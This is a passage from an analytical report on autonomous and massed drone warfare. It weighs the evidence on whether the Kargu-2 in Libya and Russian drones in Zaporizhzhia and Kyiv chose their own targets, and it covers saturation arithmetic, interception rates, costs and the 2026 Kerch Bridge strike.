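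STM's descriptions of the Kargu have changed too. *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), a product description that sUAS News published four months before the panel's report, mentions "autonomous and manual modes" and on-board machine-learning software. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, says that the strike is "fully performed by the operator". It also advertises software that lets a group of Kargus recognise and track objects.

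A newer STM brochure advertises a seeker that detects radio sources, including air-defence systems, while a person controls the attack. The seeker would make the Kargu more like Harpy in what it can detect, but unlike with Harpy, a person would still decide whether to attack. The new wording may reflect a change in the product or just more careful marketing.

Analysts disagreed less than the coverage suggested. Kallenborn told The Verge that the panel "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attacks. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but "we don't necessarily know if it was." Kallenborn also acknowledged to George Mason University that "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". McDonald added that missiles and howitzers were used in the fighting, making it harder to attribute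 casualties to any one weapon.

*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that whether the Kargu-2 counts as autonomous depends on what its software could do. If the software could carry out every step of an attack and distinguish between many kinds of target, most definitions would count the drone as autonomous. If it only locked on to an object in the camera picture and followed it, the drone was closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR guessed that the software's abilities fell somewhere between these two.

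The panel's report is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya and that somebody believed it could attack without a data link to an operator, but weak evidence that any Kargu-2 chose its own target there.

### When the target is a person

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu stresses that the Kargu-2, unlike Harpy, is designed for use against people. This makes the report from Libya matter more than it would if the drone attacked only radars. In a civil war, fighters may wear ordinary clothes and farmers may carry rifles to defend their land, and a camera cannot show why someone is carrying a rifle.

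A retreat is a particularly hard case because fleeing soldiers are still lawful targets, but those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are not. Nasu suggests that software might detect a soldier dropping a weapon, but an injured soldier may not be able to drop it, and a camera may not reveal an internal injury. A commander who knowingly used a drone that could not spare such people might in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is illegal.

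Nasu does not conclude that a person must approve every strike. A commander could avoid most of the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters by restricting the drones to an area with no civilians, which is roughly how CAPTOR worked. But restricting them would not protect a soldier trying to surrender inside the area, and this weakens the argument for using such a drone against a retreating army.

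### Why outsiders cannot tell

Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The two uses may differ only in a setting. IAI's Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of Harpy, has both a camera and a radar seeker, and IAI offers the choice of operating it with a "man in the loop" or fully autonomously.

Most of the evidence an investigator might collect cannot show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. A witness would see the drone dive in either case, and the wreckage may contain a camera and a processor, which a piloted drone may also carry. Recovered software might reveal what the drone could do but not which mode its operator had selected, and UNIDIR warns that even taking the weapon apart will not always establish its capabilities. Intercepted radio traffic would help, but silence before the impact could mean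 that jamming, a common problem in Ukraine, cut the link after a person had chosen the target, and a working video link does not prove that anybody was watching.

The operators' testimony and any mission records would be better evidence, but the armed forces involved usually control both. The Patriot accidents are well documented because the British and American armed forces investigated their own losses and published some of their findings. A government accused of letting a drone find and attack people on its own has much less reason to do so. Manufacturers are not a good substitute, because UNIDIR believes their claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a bad actor's denial that its weapons are autonomous.

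It is also unclear, Bode and Watts write, whether armies have fielded weapons like Harpy in an autonomous mode. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but its brochure gives no examples. Bode and Watts also found that gaps in public data limited what they could learn about human control over loitering munitions, and they urge governments to release more technical detail and more information about operators' training.

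This is a problem for any rule that depends on whether a weapon was acting autonomously when it attacked. Investigators can often tell from photographs and wreckage what a weapon hit and where, so limits on targets and areas, which the ICRC has proposed, should be easier to check than a ban on one operating mode.

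## Drones that strike under jamming without an operator: the war in Ukraine

In Libya, outsiders could not establish whether a person or the Kargu-2's software had chosen the targets. The evidence from Ukraine is better because Russian drones come down on Ukrainian territory, where specialists can take them apart and read the software. Most of the software used there helps pilots hit targets they have already chosen. In July 2026, however, a Russian drone with no radio link killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that its software was choosing what to hit. In December, an adviser to Ukraine's president gave a similar explanation for deadly attacks on Kyiv, but with less evidence.

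### Cutting the link

A remotely piloted drone receives commands and sends back video by radio, and many drones also rely on satellite navigation. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the operator's signal to a song. The simplest jammer drowns it out with a louder speaker, while a subtler one plays another rapper at the same speed so that the listener cannot follow the first. The officer's unit also spoofs drones by sending them false commands that seem to come from their operators.

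How a drone responds to jamming depends on its programming. Some drones keep flying, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Turning back is probably safer for people on the ground, but Secret's unit learned to exploit it and could hold a drone in one place until it ran out of fuel. Armies therefore have a reason to build drones that continue the attack by themselves, because these drones cannot be trapped this way.

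Some units instead avoid jamming by flying drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio interference does not affect. Others restore the radio link. In early February 2026 SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using, and Russia began fitting long-range drones with mesh radios, which pass a signal from one drone to the next. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a September strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, a jet-powered Geran-5 drone hit the building while a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above, filming the attack and relaying the signal. Russian footage showed the attacking drone still under control and sending video, despite jammers throughout the city.

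A chain of relays is hard to maintain over long distances when every part of it is moving. Drones that find their own targets would not need one. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that this is why Russia wants them. A long-range drone without satellites or relays can attack only known coordinates, but its own search software could let it attack moving vehicles too.

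Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". That applies to autonomy too, although countermeasures would have to target the drone's camera or software instead of its radio.

### From steering to searching

Under ordinary remote control, a person steers the drone until it hits something. The end of the flight is often the hardest part, because jammers may be right next to whatever they protect, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object in the camera picture, and software tracks it from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the link fails.

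In Ukraine, the software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres to its target, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 4 to 36 seconds, so the software is usually carrying out a decision a person made less than a minute earlier.

To search for a target, the software has to compare the camera image with the kinds of object it was trained to recognize, decide whether anything matches, and choose what to attack. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that this takes a more expensive computer than terminal guidance, but one that civilians can still buy. The most advanced systems, in their account, find and classify possible targets but leave a person to confirm the attack, a step that could be removed without new technology.

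News reports often confuse both functions with a third, navigation by camera, in which a drone compares the ground below with stored pictures to work out where it is. Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, and Molfar and AIN report that the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones now use a small modern version called Susanin. Such a drone can cross a jammed area and reach its destination without any signal, but a person still chose the destination, so the presence of camera navigation does not show that a drone chose its own target.

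Until recently, neither side seems to have used software that searches for targets on a large scale. Kateryna Bondar wrote in March 2025, in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, that the systems in use "typically do not perform the entire process of finding, selecting, and engaging targets independently". In August 2026, Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, still described machine vision in large-scale use as a tool for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

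Descriptions of newer drones often leave unclear whether a pilot must choose the target. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade use a drone called Bumblebee, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can recognise a target, lock on to it and fly to it. The drone can work "with a pilot and without one", including under jamming. That could mean that it finishes an attack alone after losing contact with its pilot, or that it does not need a pilot to choose the target.

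### How much terminal guidance helps

The best-known estimates of hit rates come from Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, who wrote that drones succeed in 10 to 20% of attacks under manual control and in around 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation (Breaking Defense, 2025). At the midpoints of these ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3. Using fewer drones would free up crews, because each mission ties up several people. Crews may also need less skill, as Euromaidan Press puts training for the new drones at half an hour.

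Terminal guidance probably helps, because a drone that loses its link 300 metres from a moving truck is likely to miss without it. The size of the gain is less certain. Bondar's report also puts the improvement at "three- or four-fold". That fits a rise from 20% to between 70 and 80%, but a rise from 10% would be seven- or eightfold. These are rough estimates from a war, where nobody assigns the same pilots to the same targets with and without the software. Units that receive new equipment early may have better pilots or more time to prepare, and companies that sell guidance software benefit from high figures.

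The hit rate also depends on which attempts count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on to a target, and 45 of those hit. The unit could correctly report a hit rate of 75% per lock or 45% per launch. Comparing 75% per lock with 15% per launch for drones without the software would greatly exaggerate the software's effect, because the first figure leaves out the drones that jamming or gunfire stopped on the way.

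The estimates are also almost two years old. Jammers, drones and decoys have changed since then, so the rates may now be higher or lower. They measure how often a drone succeeds against the target it was sent to attack, not whether software can choose the right target.

### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Bondar calls the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

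Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported that Russia was deploying an AI-equipped version of the Molniya there in large numbers. Zakharchenko warned that these drones might evade conventional drone detectors. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, so a drone that sends none is harder to notice. Removing the operator therefore has a second military advantage, which applies even where there is no jamming.

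According to the Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage, Russian operators sent the drone towards a specific petrol station. On the approach, its software was supposed to pick the final target, apparently propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded nearby, killing three people.

As evidence, Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones carried small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and specialists found stored pictures of the terrain on it, along with code that they said listed the kinds of target to attack.

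The list of target types is the best evidence that the software was choosing targets, because a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need one. The missing antenna and radio silence show that nobody was steering, but a drone that finds preset coordinates by comparing pictures of the ground would not need an antenna either, and both kinds of drone could use terrain pictures.

That part of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Reporters for The New York Times photographed two other drones of the same kind that had failed to explode, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that the computers in the photographs were its product, according to The Insider, but the company could not know what the software on them did. Even so, the evidence is far stronger than what the UN panel offered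 for the Kargu-2.

It is less clear whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as Meduza's headline put it. If a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only among the tanks there, the drone resembled the CBU-105 bomb, which the Pentagon counts as semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it saw, regardless of location, it selected its own targets in the Pentagon's sense. The answer depends on how widely the drone would search if it missed the station, which a list of target types does not show.

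Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is doing similar tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were trying out systems there that select targets independently. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

### Kyiv, 2 and 3 December 2026

On Wednesday 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), they damaged the German embassy, the National Opera House, four blocks of flats, a place of education and 37 vehicles. Mayor Vitali Klitschko said that nine people had died and 47 were injured. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* also reported nine deaths, but 49 injured, and placed the strike near the opera house at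 about 4 p.m.

The attacks continued the next day. UNN's *Нові технології російських дронів* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's page on Russian drone technology, carried headlines on 3 December reporting a strike on a shopping centre in the Obolon district, and five people dead and more than 30 injured in Kyiv since that morning.

On the evening of the 2nd, Beskrestnov wrote that Kyiv had two "domes" of jamming. One stopped Shaheds from using satellite navigation to find their targets, and the other disrupted those that people steered by radio. He said the drones were therefore attacking "anywhere", using their own guidance systems.

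According to NV, Beskrestnov said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally looks for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different method that Wednesday. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) summarised the new behaviour as striking wherever the drones happened to be.

News reports describe both searching for a target and striking on the spot as autonomous guidance, but the two are very different. A drone that searches might circle over a city until it recognises a power substation. One that simply dives at whatever is below it doesn't select a target, so it needs no artificial intelligence and is autonomous only in the sense that nobody is steering it. Beskrestnov's phrase "autonomous guidance systems" suggests the first kind, but the word "anywhere" suggests the second.

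### What the pattern of hits can prove

The deaths, the damaged buildings and the approximate number of drones are observed facts, or at least official counts that outsiders could check, while the claims about the software are inferences. Beskrestnov had reason to be well informed, since he could draw on what Ukraine's jamming crews and engineers were finding. But in the reports of his posts, he offered the public only the day's events as evidence, and a chaotic pattern of hits has several possible causes.

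The drones may have misidentified ordinary buildings as the kinds of target they were trained to recognise. They may have been using camera navigation to fly to fixed coordinates and drifted off course. Operators may have steered some of them, as Beskrestnov himself said happened at the Inkom building in September. Air defences may have damaged some, which then fell on whatever was below. Falling debris had already hit the British ambassador's residence earlier in the Russian campaign, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Advises Foreign Embassies to Leave Kyiv*.

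Some of the hits that look like errors may have been deliberate, and the damage does not show which were. Russia told foreign governments to evacuate their embassies only hours before the drone exploded near the German embassy. The timing may be a coincidence, but it would also fit an attempt to frighten diplomats.

Official explanations of Russian drone guidance have changed before. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia May Be Running Secret Mesh Relays Inside Kyiv*, Ukraine's defence technology adviser suspected that one to three hidden relays in the city were guiding Shaheds. But Beskrestnov said that the September strike had involved only a second drone with a radio, without agents or secret satellites. It is reasonable for explanations to change as evidence comes in, but such changes are a good reason not to treat the first account of a new attack as final.

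Beskrestnov also wrote that Ukraine makes its own jammers but imports the missiles that can shoot these drones down. His account, in which the jammers work and the drones still get through, supports Ukraine's request for more missiles. But it also implies that jamming may have diverted some strikes from their intended targets to other parts of the city. That is awkward for an official to say, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

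Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites AIN as saying that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones using an autonomous guidance system. The investigation by Molfar and AIN describes what Russian developers have designed and what some drones contain, which makes Beskrestnov's account plausible. Readable code from the 2 December wreckage, like the code from Zaporizhzhia, would be much better evidence.

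Kryzhanivska also reports that the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours, although such drones are more effective at night. Luzghin infers that Russia wanted to adjust its camera guidance and to learn from videos that residents posted online. Daylight would suit an ordinary camera, so the timing fits his theory. It doesn't confirm the theory, because Russia might have attacked during working hours simply to frighten people and disrupt the city, which Luzghin also counts among its aims.

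### Recognition outside the test conditions

Terminal guidance is a fairly easy task for image software, because the pilot has already decided that the object is a truck and the software only has to track it for a few seconds, in the same weather and light. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) listed terminal guidance among the specific, predictable tasks for which machine learning is simplest to put on a drone.

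Software that searches for targets must recognise objects that were not in its training pictures. It relies on whatever features separated one kind of object from another in those pictures, including accidental ones. If nearly all its pictures of fuel tanks show white cylinders on grass, it may come to depend on the white paint or the grass. Snow, smoke, dusk or a wall that hides half the tank can then make it miss a real tank or mistake something else for one. The software often gives no warning of an error, because a recognition model can give a wrong answer as high a confidence score as a right one.

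Developers can reduce the problem with better data. Bondar reports that Ukraine has retrained public AI models on its own footage from the front. This helps as long as the next battle resembles the footage. Training a model to find armoured vehicles along a tree line does little to prepare it for a street of parked vans, and the footage can become less useful if the enemy changes camouflage.

An enemy can cause the same failure deliberately with decoys. A wooden or inflatable copy of a vehicle can have the right shape and size, which may be all the software checks. A pilot watching the video might notice that the copy has left no tracks. But decoys have long fooled people too, so keeping a person in the loop is only a partial remedy.

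False alarms, which also affected Patriot, are another problem in cities. Where real targets are rare, a drone that dives at the first object its software accepts would usually hit the wrong thing, even if the software is very accurate. This hardly matters with terminal guidance, because a pilot has already found the target. Nearly all the wrong objects in central Kyiv are civilian, while many of those at the front may at least be military.

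For the same reason, Bondar's figure of 70 to 80% doesn't apply to drones that search for their own targets. If the software found the right target 60% of the time and then hit it 75% of the time, it would succeed in 45% of attacks, and some of the other 55% would end in explosions somewhere else.

Molfar and AIN write that even if the algorithms are wrong 25% of the time, the number of weapons makes up for it. This is partly true for the attacker. If 30 targets matter enough, an army can send 40 drones and expect 30 to succeed. But sending more drones increases the danger to people living nearby, because the other ten also carry explosives.

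The argument also assumes that the drones fail independently. Drones with the same software and training pictures may all make the same mistake in the same fog, which engineers call a common-mode failure. In that case, the 25% could mean that nearly all the drones work on three days out of four and nearly all fail on the fourth, when sending more would not help.

### No way to call it back

The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so the Russian crew could not have recalled them after launch, even if it had learned that a bus full of children had stopped at the petrol station. The crew could not have seen the bus through a drone's camera either, because the camera sent its picture only to the onboard computer. Better recognition software would not solve this, because the software was looking for propane tanks and could correctly identify one even with a bus beside it.

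The drones over Kyiv may have started with a working link. If so, Ukraine's jamming left the attackers unable to aim the drones or stop them. Beskrestnov says an ordinary Shahed would then keep looking for a target until its fuel ran out. The situation on the ground can change completely in that time, and an order to cease fire would not reach the drone.

Jamming can protect a power station or a headquarters, but Beskrestnov says it can neither bring down a Shahed nor steer it to a particular area, so the drone may come down on an apartment building instead. If the defenders turned the jammers off, Russian operators could aim the drones again, as they did in September when they hit an office building. The published facts don't show which choice would have led to fewer deaths on 2 December.

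The attackers have more choice, because they decide before launch what a drone will do when it loses its link. They can limit how far and how long it searches, or programme it to turn back or come down in an empty area. Each option has a military drawback. A short search finds fewer targets, and Secret's unit showed how an enemy can exploit a drone that turns back. Russia could expect its drones to meet jamming over Kyiv, so whatever they did after losing the signal was part of the attack plan.

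## Massed drone attacks on air defences: the Geran campaign and the Kerch Bridge

The 29 drones that attacked Kyiv on 2 December were a small raid by the standards of this war. Russia often sends several hundred drones in a night, and Moscow has counted more than 1,400 Ukrainian drones in one night. Most of Russia's are Gerans, its versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed. A few may have picked their own targets over Kyiv, but Gerans generally fly to places that people chose before launch, and they do not adjust to one another on the way. Their raids are therefore a good test of the claim that numbers alone can overwhelm a defence.

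### How saturation works

A defence has a limited number of launchers, guns and crews, and each crew needs time to find a target, fire and check the result. Suppose a city's defenders can engage 80 drones during a raid and stop 90% of those they engage. If 50 drones come, five get through. If 100 come, the defenders miss eight of the 80 they engage and never fire at the other 20, so 28 get through. If 200 come, 128 get through, more than four times as many as in the raid of 100.

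If N drones attack and the defenders can engage at most C of them, stopping a share p of those they engage, then N − p × min(N, C) get through. In this example, one in ten extra drones gets through until the attack reaches the limit C, and every extra drone gets through after that. A defence can therefore look excellent for months and then fail on a night when the attack exceeds that limit, even though its crews and weapons are as good as before.

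The limit applies to one place and one period. Four raids of 50 drones on different nights would get 20 through in total, against 128 if the same 200 came together. A raid of 600 spread over a whole country may not saturate the defences anywhere. Faster drones lower the limit because each crew has time to fire at fewer of them. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes ten minutes to cross 30 kilometres of defended ground, while one at 500 km/h takes less than four.

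*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a US Navy project, studied the same problem for ships when such attacks were still hypothetical. It simulated eight small explosive drones attacking a destroyer that defended itself with guns. Despite the title, the drones did not coordinate. Over 500 runs, an average of 3.82 hit the ship. With ten drones the average rose to 5.4, so the two extra drones added about 0.8 hits each, compared with less than half a hit each for the first eight, as expected when a defence is saturated. But the model was a spreadsheet with placeholder values, so it does not show how well a real destroyer would do.

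The project also priced the remedies. Extra guns cut the average number of hits from 3.82 to 2.50, for $816 million across 62 ships. Adding jammers and decoys cut it to 1.12 but raised the total cost to $2,862 million. The second step cost more than twice as much per hit avoided as the first.

### What happened to the interception rate

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* reports that Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones at Ukraine from September 2022 to December 2024, and that about 90% of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets. The raids then grew much larger. On the night of 22 December 2025, Russia sent 635 drones and 38 missiles. Ukraine's air force said that it stopped 587 of the drones, or 92%, and that 39 hit 21 places, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine shoots down 587 drones as Russia launches 673-target night assault*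 (2025).

The interception rate did not fall as the raids grew, as it should have if numbers alone overwhelmed defences. One reason is probably that the drones took off from several regions and flew to many places, so they may not have exceeded what the defences could handle at any of them. Ukraine was also improving its defences. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes a network of radars, microphones and cameras that directs small electric interceptor drones with onboard terminal guidance towards Gerans. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones*, such interceptors accounted for about 10% of the Shahed-type drones over the winter and roughly half by early June 2026.

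Russia responded by fitting its drones with jet engines. The older Geran-2 flies at 150 to 180 km/h, and the first jet version roughly doubled that speed. Later versions are faster still and can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026). Russia launched about 300 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. It launched about 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*.

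The effect on interception rates was quick. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 95 to 98% of propeller-driven Shaheds in the winter, but only 79% of all drones on 31 August. The share getting through therefore rose from at most 5% to 21%.

The jets probably got through because they were fast, rather than because they saturated the defences. Russia was sending them towards Kyiv in smaller batches than before, typically three or four every half hour and sometimes as many as ten. A defence that can engage dozens of slow drones should not run out of capacity against ten. The attacks did wear people down, and on 27 August Kyiv had 13 air-raid alerts, which lasted 15 hours in total.

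The rates have since recovered. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 jet-powered drones Russia launched in September. By early December it was stopping at least 80%, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) give the monthly and weekly figures in between.

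| Period in 2026 | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | no figure | 95–98% | Meduza |
| September | 55% | no figure | Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December | at least 80% | 95–100% | Fenbert |

These percentages overstate the improvement for people on the ground. Ukraine's crews had become far better at stopping jets, but Russia was launching more of them, so nearly as many still got through. At a rate of 55%, about 1,230 jets got through in September, or 285 a week. The October rates and the Armed Forces of Ukraine's count of 6,473 Shahed-type drones that month imply roughly 3,900 jets, of which about 1,300 got through. In the last full week of November, 255 got through.

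Launching more drones does help the attacker, but mostly because more get through in total, rather than because they saturate the defence. Ukraine's interception rate rose as the number of jet drones rose, whereas saturation would have lowered it. More drones still got through because Russia launched so many more, even though a smaller share of them succeeded.

The type of drone seems to matter more than the size of the raid. On the night before the 2 December attack on Kyiv, Russia sent only 77 drones, compared with 707 in the largest night raid of November. Jet drones made up 52 of the 77, and Ukraine again stopped a smaller share of them than of the others, according to Vivdych (2026), *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*. Jet drones made up 44% of those launched in November's night raids but about two-thirds of those that Ukraine failed to stop, based on the tally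 in Owl Insight (2026), *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*.

### Decoys and who does the counting

Russia mixes cheap decoys with its armed drones. In the example above, suppose that 40 of the 100 drones are decoys. If the defenders could tell them apart, they would engage all 60 armed drones, and six would get through. If they could not, they would waste many of their 80 engagements on decoys, and about 17 armed drones would get through.

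Decoys also distort interception rates. If defenders stop 90 of 100 drones, including all 40 decoys, the official rate is 90%, but they have stopped only 50 of the 60 armed drones, or 83%. CSIS warns that its data do not separate real Shaheds from decoys, so Russia may be getting more from each real Shahed than CSIS estimates.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 intercepted attack drones and decoys, which is more than the 6,473 that the Armed Forces of Ukraine say Russia launched. The ministry's figure is higher because it includes Parodiya decoys and the cheaper Gerbera drones, while the Armed Forces count only Shaheds. The Armed Forces report 4,859 interceptions, which suggests that about a third of the drones and decoys Ukraine brought down in October were cheaper than a Shahed.

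Almost all these figures come from the defender, who has reasons to overstate interception rates, to reassure the public, and to understate them, to support requests for missiles. Drapatyi's 95 to 100% for ordinary Shaheds is higher than the 91% the General Staff gave for all non-jet drones a week earlier, although the categories may differ. Photographs of wreckage and damaged buildings confirm the general picture, but outsiders cannot check the nightly totals.

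Russia's figures are even less useful. Its defence ministry publishes the number of Ukrainian drones it has destroyed but not the number that attacked, so nobody can calculate an interception rate. Owl Insight considers the figures heavily manipulated, because residents keep posting pictures of targets that drones have hit.

### The price of a shot

A defender can stop nearly every drone and still lose if each shot costs too much. Early in the campaign, a Shahed cost perhaps $20,000 to make. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that a Soviet-designed S-300 missile cost about $140,000 and one for the Western NASAMS system up to $500,000. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that shooting down a drone was still cheaper than rebuilding a power station.

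Barros has a point, because a single shot should be judged against the damage it is expected to prevent, not the price of the drone. If a drone has an even chance of destroying equipment worth $10 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so a $1 million missile is worth firing even at a drone that cost $35,000. The price comparison matters over months, when the defender has to replace the missiles. CSIS put monthly American production at 137 AIM-9X missiles, which NASAMS can fire, and 48 Patriot interceptors. Even if Ukraine had received all of them and each had brought down a jet, they would have stopped fewer than 5% of the jets that Russia seems to have launched in October.

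Interceptor drones largely solved this problem for the slower Gerans. Ukrainian manufacturers sell them for up to $3,000 on average, and one model, the P1-Sun, had brought down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026 by late April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). In Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine spends $10,000 to shoot down a drone* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said that stopping one Shahed costs about $10,000 in total, while a Patriot missile costs $4 million. He priced an interceptor at $3,000 to $5,000, which implies that Ukraine uses two or three for each Shahed it stops.

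Whether Ukraine spends less than Russia in this exchange depends on the price of a Shahed, which nobody outside Russia knows well. CSIS used $35,000, and at that price Ukraine spends less than a third of what Russia does. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Shaheds cost $10,000 each* (2026) reported that Zelensky has also given a figure of about $10,000. At that price, the two sides would spend roughly the same amount.

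The attacker's cost per target may explain the switch to jets. CSIS calculated that, at $35,000 per drone and with one in ten getting through, Russia paid about $350,000 for each target it struck, compared with around $1 million for its most cost-effective missile. If Ukraine stops 97% of the drones, as it did in the winter, the cost per target rises to nearly $1.2 million and the advantage over missiles disappears. Meduza reports estimates that a jet costs several times as much as the older model. If it costs four times as much, or $140,000, and 23% get through, as in late November, each target would cost about $610,000, roughly half what the slow drones cost per target at their least effective.

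The jets also made defence expensive again. A Ukrainian war charity estimates that stopping one can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, 2026). F-16 fighters bring down 40% of the jets, but Drapatyi says the fighters' air-to-air missiles are in short supply. Faster interceptor drones exist, but a member of Ukraine's parliamentary defence committee told NV that the hard part is producing them cheaply in large numbers (*Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026).

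Russia apparently expects the jet drones to remain worth the money. Zelensky says internal Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on them and on loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

### The Kerch Bridge

Ukraine sends drones in even larger numbers. Russia's defence ministry says it shot down an average of 118 a day at the start of 2026 and 537 a day in November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The two largest raids, on consecutive nights in November, coincided with the attack that cut the Kerch Bridge.

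The bridge is a 19-kilometre road and rail crossing between Russia and occupied Crimea, and Russia defended it heavily. Ukraine had already attacked it with a truck bomb in 2022, sea drones in 2023 and underwater explosives in 2025. Cruise (2026) writes in *Putin's Bridge* that Russia repaired it each time.

The preparations in 2026 took months. In early August a Ukrainian sea drone approached Crimea and released aerial drones, which flew inland and destroyed air-defence systems. *The Kerch Bridge Strike and the Evolution of War* (Krudy, 2026) describes this as one of several such operations over the summer. Ukraine's security service then planned a seven-stage operation that lasted about a month. Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces "gradually destroyed" air defences, radars and jamming equipment on the way to the bridge (Altman, 2026, *What We Know About Ukraine's Strikes That Cut Russia's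 Kerch Bridge*).

On the night of 15 November the Russian government counted 1,336 Ukrainian drones over several regions. At about 5:38 a.m. a propeller-driven drone hit one of the arches that support the road on the Kerch Bridge, and the arch was visibly leaning afterwards. Russian media reported that afternoon that the road had reopened, one direction at a time, and the Kremlin's spokesman called the damage minor (Newdick, 2026, *Russia's Prized Kerch Bridge Struck In Ukrainian Drone Onslaught*).

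The following night Moscow counted 1,441 drones, its highest figure of the year. This time Ukraine combined long-range drones with cruise missiles and shorter-range drones. According to Zelensky, Palianytsia drones struck the road section, while Neptune, Ruta and Flamingo cruise missiles struck the railway. The damaged road arch and the span beneath it fell into the strait. The railway arch was damaged, but its section stayed up. *The Kerch Bridge Strike* (Hoffmann, 2026) dates the whole series of strikes to 16–19 November.

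The road has been closed ever since. Cruise writes that the Russian garrison in Crimea now depends on the damaged railway and a single highway through occupied territory, because Ukraine has also sunk or damaged most of the heavy ferries and hit the bridges into northern Crimea.

### Mass, sequence or warheads

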